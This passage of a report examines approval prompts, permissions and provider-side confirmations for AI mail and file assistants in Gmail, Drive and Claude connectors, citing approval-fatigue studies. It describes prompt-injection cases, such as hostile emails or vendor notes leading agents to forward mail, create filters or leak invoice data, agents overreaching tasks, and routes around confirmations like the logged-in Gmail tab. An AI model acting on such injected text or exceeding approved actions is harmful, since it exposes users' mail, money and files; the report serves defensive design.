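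A forwarding filter is worse still, because it keeps sending copies of new mail to someone else even after the user revokes the assistant's token. The example assistant can't create one with gmail.modify, but it could through the logged-in Gmail tab.

The time limits only help a user who notices the mistake. Someone who never checks the trash will lose a wrongly trashed message after 30 days without knowing it was there. Trashing one message by mistake may therefore do more lasting harm than trashing five hundred, because anyone would notice five hundred missing messages.

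By these standards, permanently deleting, sending, forwarding, sharing and creating forwarding filters are destructive actions, and the assistant should ask the user before each one. It doesn't need to ask before labelling or archiving. Trashing, overwriting and moving files fall in between, and the number of items matters more than the type of action.

### Claude's Google connectors

In August 2026, Anthropic gave Claude's Gmail connector the ability to send mail, which alarmed some users. One told Anthropic on X that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next", as quoted in TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*.

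According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can now send, reply to and forward mail in Gmail, and share, move and trash files in Drive. By default it asks for approval before each of these actions. On Team and Enterprise plans, the organization's owners decide whether members can let Claude take them without asking. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Claude can also trash or archive email but can't delete it permanently, and advises users to keep approval on.

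The October version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* described user approval as the default without qualification, but the newer version adds "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, Claude can send an email or share a file without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organization requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve actions themselves can switch to Manual mode, or set a tool's permission to "Always ask" where that option exists.

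On 22 October, Anthropic updated *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) to announce that Auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Someone who connected Gmail in September and never changed the settings may therefore have gone from seeing every reply before it was sent to seeing only those the check stops. This is the same problem as a new feature using an old permission grant, except that here only the approval rule changed.

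Since July 2026, Claude's Microsoft 365 connector has been able to send and organize mail, change mailbox settings, and create and update OneDrive files. Microsoft accounts have an extra barrier: according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, administrators must first consent to the wider permissions in Microsoft's system and turn on the tools for the organization. However, they approve access for everyone at once, without reviewing individual emails.

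### How often do people approve?

The largest figures come from programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to each request.

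If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a careful person should approve about 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. A better measure is how often people refuse the rare harmful request. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task, replacing one approval prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

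Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

These results favour a change that Anthropic was making to its own product, and the testers had nothing to lose in the test environment. People may well read more carefully when an agent is about to email their employer. Anthropic also says the figures apply only to Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check would identify an email that shouldn't go out. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had gone too far, the check missed 17%. Anthropic found that in these misses the check had usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work or an inbox doesn't authorize every way of doing so.

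People also turn prompts off altogether. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files, 105 of which involved user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to decide. Some reports fell into both groups.

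### Approvals outside programming

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who don't work in software and so are closer to the typical user of a mail assistant. The participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, a trip and some purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

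The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the actions the user hadn't requested. Only 7 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, a step nobody had requested but many travellers would appreciate. The study counts this as a failure to block, so its figures are better evidence of how often people let an agent expand a task than of how often they approve harmful actions.

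For another group of 44 participants, a model handled eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no more than the group that decided on all 18 actions. Showing fewer prompts saves time, but it doesn't by itself make people more careful. A session of 18 prompts may be too short to cause much fatigue.

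A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed those decisions. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, and overall they blocked only about 40%. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that users would be safer if they could write their own rules.

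People were approving permissions without paying attention before AI agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the list of permissions when they installed an app, and just 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. At the time, Android showed the whole list before the user had opened the app. A prompt for one email is much easier to judge, so these figures don't predict how people will treat an assistant's prompts.

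### What should an approval show?

A permission prompt can be accurate and still leave out a fact the user needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice task. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hostile note from a vendor makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

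The researchers tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
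| Also the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version showed the user that the attachment had been built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether to refuse. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the summary may not have helped. When the danger depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

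Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. In a real mailbox, perhaps one request in several thousand would be unsafe. Anthropic's testers, who each saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, did far worse than Yan's participants or these volunteers. Rarity is a reasonable guess at the reason, though the three studies differ in too many ways to prove it. If the guess is right, users of a mail assistant would miss a larger share of unsafe requests than these results suggest.

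An approval prompt should describe the effect of the action, because an unlabel_thread call with a long identifier means nothing to most people. Before archiving a message, the assistant should show the sender and subject and explain that the message will leave the inbox. Before sharing files, it should name the files and the recipient and explain whether the recipient can edit them.

**Each approval should apply only to the exact action the user saw.** The software should store the recipients, attachments and file identifiers the user approved, and block any other action. If the model adds a recipient afterwards, the software has to ask again. Sharing a folder needs extra care because a person who gets access today can also read files the assistant saves there later, which the user did not see when approving.

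**Ordinary code should write the prompt's description of each action.** It should use Google's records, because a misled model might describe forwarding an inbox as a "weekly summary". Anthropic applies the same principle to its automated check, which receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not Claude's explanations. In Anthropic's tests, the check did worse when it also received Claude's messages and the tools' output. The approval button also has to be somewhere the model and other software can't press it. LayerX could supply Claude's approval itself, and a simulated click started Claude's preset tasks. Even if the button is protected, an attacker can choose an email's subject line, so the prompt should clearly show it as quoted text.

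**Group similar items, with the unusual ones on top.** Nobody will read thirty separate prompts about newsletters, but one prompt that just says "Archive 30 messages?" hides the mistake. An invented preview for the example assistant might look like this:

```
ARCHIVE 30 MESSAGES
You asked: "Archive my newsletters"

New senders (2)
  Harbour Bank     "Unusual sign-in to your account"
  Garden Weekly    "Welcome to our newsletter"

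Senders you have archived before (28)     [Show all]

[Archive only the 28]   [Archive all 30]   [Cancel]
```

The bank's warning is hard to miss in this grouping, though a user could easily overlook it in an alphabetical list of thirty. The grouping relies on the user's history, which a stranger's email can't change.

Some evidence suggests that people look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The rejected plans weren't necessarily dangerous, since a programmer may reject a plan just because it is a poor way to build something. People may also prefer confirmations during a task to a single one at the end, as 48 participants did in an earlier study described in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). A mail assistant could ask after sorting the newsletters and before archiving any.

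A grouped approval can cover too much. In Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, the user approved a plan that included the Drive website, which allowed every file to be shared. The "Allow all for this website" button in the extension's side panel has the same weakness in Gmail, where one click allows both archiving and sending. A grouped approval should cover one kind of action on a list of items the user can see.

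### How many prompts would the morning routine need?

Suppose the example assistant finds 30 newsletters on an ordinary morning, labels and archives each one with separate calls, drafts two replies and saves three invoices, all without mistakes. These numbers are invented, but many inboxes are at least this busy.

| Rule | Prompts per morning | What could happen without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every write | 65 | Nothing |
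| Ask only before destructive actions | 0 | The assistant archives a fraud warning |
| Ask only when a run would change more than 20 items of one kind | 1 | The assistant emails one invoice to a stranger |

The 65 prompts cover 30 labels, 30 archived messages, two drafts and three files. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt, and at that speed, 65 prompts would take almost nine minutes every morning. At the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for their simplest prompt, they would take nearly 18 minutes. Selecting thirty newsletters and clicking Archive by hand is quicker. The user would also reach the 50th prompt before finishing the first morning's mail, and by that point Anthropic's testers were catching only one dangerous command in twenty.

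Asking only about destructive actions avoids this almost completely. On most days the user would see no prompt, so a prompt would signal that something unusual was happening. However, the number of prompts depends on how the user has set up the account. If an outside bookkeeper can open the invoice folder, saving a file there discloses it to the bookkeeper, and the assistant would have to ask about the three invoices, preferably in one prompt.

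The count rule catches a different mistake, such as archiving the whole inbox. The software has to count items over the whole run, or the assistant could archive 20 messages at a time and never trigger a prompt.

With both rules in place, the user would see about one prompt on an ordinary morning, for the batch of newsletters. The assistant could still archive the bank's warning without asking on a day with only 15 newsletters. For easily reversed actions like this, an undo button protects the user better than another prompt.

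### Delay and undo

If the example assistant stopped at the first prompt of an unattended run, it couldn't finish the routine until the user sat down. Using a delay instead of a prompt lets it finish most of the work and gives the user some time to object.

The simplest way to delay outgoing mail is to have the assistant save a draft, which the user approves by clicking Send. This is as strong as a per-action prompt and less annoying, because the user has to read the reply anyway. If the assistant has to send mail itself, the software can hold each message for, say, an hour and notify the user. The model must not be able to control the hold, or instructions in a hostile email could make the model skip it.

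With a timed delay, silence counts as consent. An attacker could send the hostile email late on a Friday, and a one-hour hold would end long before the user looked at a phone. Held messages can also arrive too late to be useful. A delay is a good second protection for a reply to a known colleague, but mail to a new address should wait until the user approves it.

The assistant could give newsletters a label such as "Archiving tomorrow" and leave them in the inbox for a day. The user would see them while reading mail and could remove the label from anything important. The inbox would always contain one day's newsletters, which most people could probably tolerate.

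Undo lets the user reverse an action after the assistant has taken it. Gmail lets a user put an archived message back, but to undo a whole morning of the assistant's changes, the user has to know which messages it touched. The software should record each message's labels and each file's folder before every change, and offer one button that restores them all. Reversing a bulk move of several hundred files would otherwise take hours.

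Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the user's project without asking and without the automated check, because programmers keep a history of every version and can review and undo the changes. Gmail keeps no such history for labels, so a mail assistant's developer would have to build one. Drive keeps earlier versions of files, but the user may pay an invoice with altered bank details before anyone restores the right version.

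Undoing an action can't retrieve information that has left the account. Anthropic advises users to stay close or switch to manual approval for work involving money, messages sent in their name and important files. The example assistant's user can follow this advice with little inconvenience, because the assistant's routine never requires it to send a message or share a file. If it asks to do either, the user has good reason to refuse.

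## What changes when the account provider enforces the limits?

If Google's server asks for the user's approval, neither the assistant's vendor nor a misled model can bypass the request. On 24 November 2026 Google announced rules of this kind for AI agents that use Gmail, Drive and its other Workspace services. The rules add protection for assistants that work through connectors, but they don't narrow the access that tokens grant, and they probably don't affect an assistant that clicks in the logged-in Gmail tab.

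### What applies now and what comes later

Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes two ways for agents to access Workspace. Assistants that run in the cloud or on the web use the MCP servers, which had been in preview until then. An agent on the user's own computer can use the Workspace command-line interface (CLI) to work with the same services through typed commands, much as OpenClaw did when it cleared Summer Yue's inbox.

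The table combines the announcement with Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) and Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2026, with a rollout of about two weeks | MCP servers and CLI open to all developers; confirmation of sensitive actions; data-loss rules; audit logs; revocation by administrators |
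| 1 February 2027 | Agents must use Google's routes; those that call the ordinary interface directly get only the lowest quotas |
| 1 April 2027 | Charges for projects with higher quotas |
| Planned | Time-limited approvals; a record of agent activity for users, with a way to revoke access; a way to keep agents out of chosen emails, files and folders |

The planned features could help the example assistant's user more than the current ones. If the user could block agents from reaching mail sent by the bank and the accountant, the assistant couldn't archive those messages by mistake. No Gmail scope can block access by sender. Time-limited approvals might also end the assistant's standing permission on a set date. Help Net Security gives no release date for either feature.

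Outside agents need their own OAuth clients so that administrators and users can tell them apart from ordinary applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, Google's MCP servers reject any client that isn't marked as an agent. The exception is service accounts, which an administrator can authorize to act for users across an organization. The servers accept these unmarked but still prompt for confirmation before sensitive actions.

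Data-loss rules let an organization stop certain information, such as files labeled "confidential", from leaving. Google now checks agents' requests against these rules, so it might block a misled assistant from emailing a payroll file even if the assistant's token allows sending. Someone with a personal Gmail account has no administrator to write such rules.

The audit log records both the agent's actions and the user's approvals, which makes it easier to check later whether a person agreed to something. Google also says that revoking an OAuth grant ends access immediately, according to Help Net Security. But revocation helps only once somebody has noticed the problem, and in the Drift case Google revoked the email tokens nineteen days after the attackers used them.

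### How Google's server asks the user

Suppose a hostile email persuades the example assistant to forward a message to a stranger, and that the assistant uses Google's Gmail server.

1. The model calls the server's forwarding tool.
2. The server doesn't forward the message yet. It returns a form that asks for the user's approval, a feature of the Model Context Protocol called form elicitation.
3. The AI application that runs the assistant displays the form and returns the user's answer.
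4. The server forwards the message only if the user approved it and no administrator's rule blocks it.

Enforcement by the account provider could restore a safeguard that the assistant's vendor has removed. In Auto mode, for example, Claude can send an email without asking the user. If its connector used Google's server, the user would still see a confirmation form.

The third step is the weakest. Google gives developers recommendations for the approval screen, but it relies on their software to show the form properly and return the user's actual answer. LayerX showed with Claude's extension that other software could supply an approval in the user's place. The CLI has a similar weakness, because an agent that types commands in a terminal might also be able to answer a question there.

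Google's examples of sensitive actions include sending mail, updating or trashing files, and accessing shared data. Help Net Security adds changes to Drive sharing and bulk edits. So if a hostile email led the assistant to try to change the bank details in last month's invoice, the user should see an approval form before the file changes. Mynavi News reports that administrators set the policy and that the assistant can write drafts without approval. It mentions approval only for mail to people outside the organization, so a message to a colleague might not need it.

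Labelling and archiving aren't among the examples, so the assistant could probably still archive the bank's fraud warning without asking. Archiving 30 messages might count as a bulk edit, but Google's guide doesn't give a number.

Google has also had to address duplicate prompts, since many AI applications already ask for approval. In the Drive setup guide, as it stood on 27 November, Google told users to set their application's own prompts to "Always allow" for Workspace servers. Anyone who followed that advice would lose the application's prompts for actions that Google's form doesn't cover. Google gives more careful advice in the Gmail guide of 30 November, where it tells developers to keep the application's own permission rules active and describes reducing local prompts as optional.

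During an unattended morning run, nobody is there to answer an approval form. For applications that can't display forms, Google offers a second address for the Gmail and Drive servers, which leaves out tools that normally need approval. The example assistant loses little by using this address, because labelling, archiving and drafting aren't on Google's list of sensitive actions. But if an outside bookkeeper has access to the invoice folder, the assistant may still need approval to use that folder.

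### Does a short list of tools limit the token?

When the Gmail server's preview began on 22 April 2026, Google's *Gmail API release notes* described it as a way to read mail, create drafts and label messages. On 26 November, Smith (2026) reported in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that the server still couldn't send mail. Google's setup guides listed more tools within days of that article.

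| Action | Smith, 26 November | Google's guides, 27 and 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Send, reply to or forward mail | Partners only | Listed |
| Edit a draft | Partners only | Listed |
| Create a mail filter | Missing | Listed |
| Download an attachment from Gmail | Missing | No tool with that name |
| Trash a Drive file | Missing | Listed |
| Move or rename a Drive file | Missing | A tool for updating files, with no details |
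| Share a Drive file | Missing | Not listed |

According to a Google page on quotas, quoted by Smith, the tools for sending and editing drafts "require partner access and aren't generally available". The Gmail guide lists the same tools without mentioning partners. Google may have opened them to everyone, or the guide may include tools that only partners can use. A developer can check whether a particular project has access by connecting to the server and looking at the tools it offers.

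Google promised confirmation for an action that most developers' agents reportedly couldn't perform. Restricted access to the tools would also explain this, because the confirmation would apply to partners' agents. According to Help Net Security, the confirmation also applies to the CLI.

With no attachment tool, the example assistant can file invoices through Google's servers only if the tools for reading messages return attachments. From February, it won't be allowed to use the ordinary Gmail interface instead.

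**A missing tool doesn't narrow the token's scope.** On 23 November, Google's general setup guide still listed only gmail.readonly and gmail.compose for the Gmail server. Because gmail.compose permits sending, other code with the same token could send mail through the ordinary Gmail interface. Google's form wouldn't appear there because it is part of the MCP servers and the CLI.

An assistant can also gain a tool, such as one for sending email, without a new consent screen. Google advertises that agents that look up their tools each time they run benefit automatically from server improvements. When this happens, the confirmation form matters more than the original consent.

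In its Gmail guide of 30 November, Google adds two scopes to the first two: gmail.modify, and gmail.settings.basic for assistants that create filters. The example assistant needs gmail.modify to archive newsletters but doesn't need gmail.settings.basic. With that scope, a hostile email could lead the assistant to create a filter that archives every message from the user's bank. The filter would remain after the user revoked the assistant's access, so the user could miss fraud warnings for months.

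The Drive server's scope for changing files (drive.file) is narrower than its scope for reading them (drive.readonly). A note like the one in the Comet attack could make the example assistant trash only its own invoices, and only if the user approved. But with drive.readonly, a misled assistant could read a private contract and copy its text into a draft. Filing invoices doesn't require drive.readonly, so a developer who wants to limit leaks should try leaving it out.

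### Do the rules reach the logged-in tab?

Google can enforce the new rules only when it can tell that a request comes from an agent. A connector's request includes a client ID, so Google can check the agent mark, count the request and charge for it. When the assistant clicks in the Gmail tab, the browser sends the user's cookie and no client ID. The assistant can press Send there without triggering the form, although an organization's data-loss rules may still catch the message if they also cover employees' own messages.

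It is less clear whether the contract covers an assistant working in a browser tab. The Workspace AI Tools Addendum, which Google added to its API terms, applies to what it calls a "GWS Access Tool". According to Smith, who quotes the addendum, any such tool that an AI agent drives "must use a Google MCP", and developers may not disguise an agent to avoid this rule. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine report that the command-line interface is also acceptable.

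According to Smith, the definitions are broad and include any "connector, proxy, command line interface, or third-party service". Under a broad reading, a browser extension could count as a third-party service. But an extension that only clicks doesn't use the interfaces these terms were written for, and a company that sells only such an extension may never have accepted them. Anthropic offers both connectors and an extension, so it is harder for it to argue that the terms don't apply to it.

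The rules may even make the Gmail tab more attractive to developers, because an assistant that clicks there lets them pay nothing per request, avoid quotas and add features without waiting for Google to provide a tool. Limits in the browser itself, such as lists of allowed sites, can't allow reading in Gmail while blocking sending. A user who wants Google's confirmations to apply to the assistant therefore has to keep it out of the tab.

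### Should Google decide how other companies' agents connect?

Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google as arguing that its older interfaces suited "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". This is a fair description of the confused deputy problem. Google executives Chandu Thota and Brad Calder concluded that policy checks and human confirmation "have to live in the request path". When Google first announced the usage tiers in May, it also cited API abuse and unintended large-scale data transfers as reasons.

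These are good reasons for confirmations and for some kind of quota. They explain less about the prices and the unequal access to tools.

Gerke's *Google zieht die Zügel an* reports that the free tier allows each project 5,000 MCP server requests a day per Workspace service. From 1 April, projects on the paid tier pay for every Gmail, Calendar and Drive request. Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* adds that some operations count as several requests, and that some of the ordinary interfaces keep a free daily allowance on the paid tier.

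The free tier is ample for one person with a private connector. In the earlier invented example, the assistant makes 62 changes in Gmail in one morning, and about 100 requests in total once searches and message reads are counted. A vendor that runs the same routine for all its customers through one project would reach 5,000 requests with only 50 users.

Google says more than 99% of active developers stay within the free quotas, according to Gerke. That figure is a share of developers, not users, and the rest probably include the vendors with the most customers.

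Charging per request could also discourage some safeguards, because code that checks a message's real sender before archiving it, or records its labels so the user can undo the change, may have to make extra requests. Making these extra requests free would avoid this.

Smith's main complaint is that a large company's agent can send mail through an approved route, while an independent developer's agent can only leave drafts, even if both users granted the same scopes. From February, the independent developer can't switch to the ordinary interface without breaking the terms. Google hadn't said who qualifies as a partner. If the Gmail guide of 30 November describes what every developer can use, most of this complaint no longer applies.

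Smith points to Claude's Google connector, which can send and forward mail, as a sign that Anthropic has partner access. This is weak evidence, because until February an agent may still send mail through the ordinary Gmail interface.

After that date, the ordinary interface will still accept requests from agents, but only at the free tier's quotas. Google can also restrict an application's access or suspend the developer's account. The lower quotas would slow down an agent that copied thousands of mailboxes but wouldn't stop one from sending a single harmful email. Since developers themselves declare whether an application is an agent, a dishonest developer could keep the higher quotas until Google noticed.

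Gemini also works with a user's mail and files, so Google now sets the price, quotas and available tools for its competitors. According to Smith, the Addendum forbids developers to use Workspace data to build a competing Workspace product. The confirmation rules apply to outside agents, while Gemini has its own safeguard, the Action Safety Agent. That safeguard isn't necessarily weaker, but customers can't easily compare the two without published failure rates. The objection that Google sets the rules for its competitors would be much less serious if Gemini had to pass the same checks on the same server.

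The Addendum's data rules have a clearer benefit for users. Smith reports that developers may process Workspace data only for tasks the user has authorized, must delete it when the user disconnects, and may not train models on it. Google can also limit storage of material derived from an account, such as a searchable index of the inbox, to 30 days. An assistant that answers questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild its index every month. Less stored data means less for a thief to take from the vendor. However, the rules are contractual, and Google can't directly see what a vendor keeps on its own servers. As Smith describes it, the 30-day limit also doesn't cover refresh tokens, which made the Drift theft possible.

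### Workspace Studio and Microsoft

In Workspace Studio, Google's workflow automation product, the user chooses the steps in advance and grants permissions for each one. The example routine could run as a flow that picks out newsletters, labels and archives them, drafts replies and saves attachments. A malicious newsletter might cause the AI step to misidentify emails, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the inbox.

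The fixed steps provide more of the protection than the permissions do. Google lists archiving and deleting as a single step with gmail.modify. "Draft a reply" and "Reply to an email" have the same scopes, and "Draft an email" includes gmail.send even though it only writes a draft. With the AI step's full access to Drive, the whole flow would have broader permissions than the example assistant, which has gmail.modify and drive.file.

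A scope list also may not show every way data can leave. The "Send webhook" step, which sends data to an outside web address, needs no Google scope. If a flow combines it with a step that reads incoming mail, an administrator who checks only the scopes sees read access to Gmail but no sign that data could leak.

Administrators can pause a flow or remove one kind of access, such as Drive, while leaving Gmail in place. For flows with AI steps, they can also choose which sources Gemini uses, such as internal documents or public websites. Google gives administrators a separate setting for what it calls "work agents". By default, these agents can request access to all Google data, but an administrator can restrict an agent to particular scopes or block its access. An organization that keeps the default relies on its employees to refuse requests that are too broad.

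Microsoft already had limits on requests to Graph, its programming interface for Outlook and OneDrive. Playtech, citing Business Insider, reports that these limits aren't the same as Google's charges for agents. Microsoft also has a separate permission for sending email, Mail.Send. Without it, neither an Outlook assistant nor a thief who steals its token can send a draft through Graph. In Gmail, by contrast, the user depends on the MCP server to ask for confirmation before sending.
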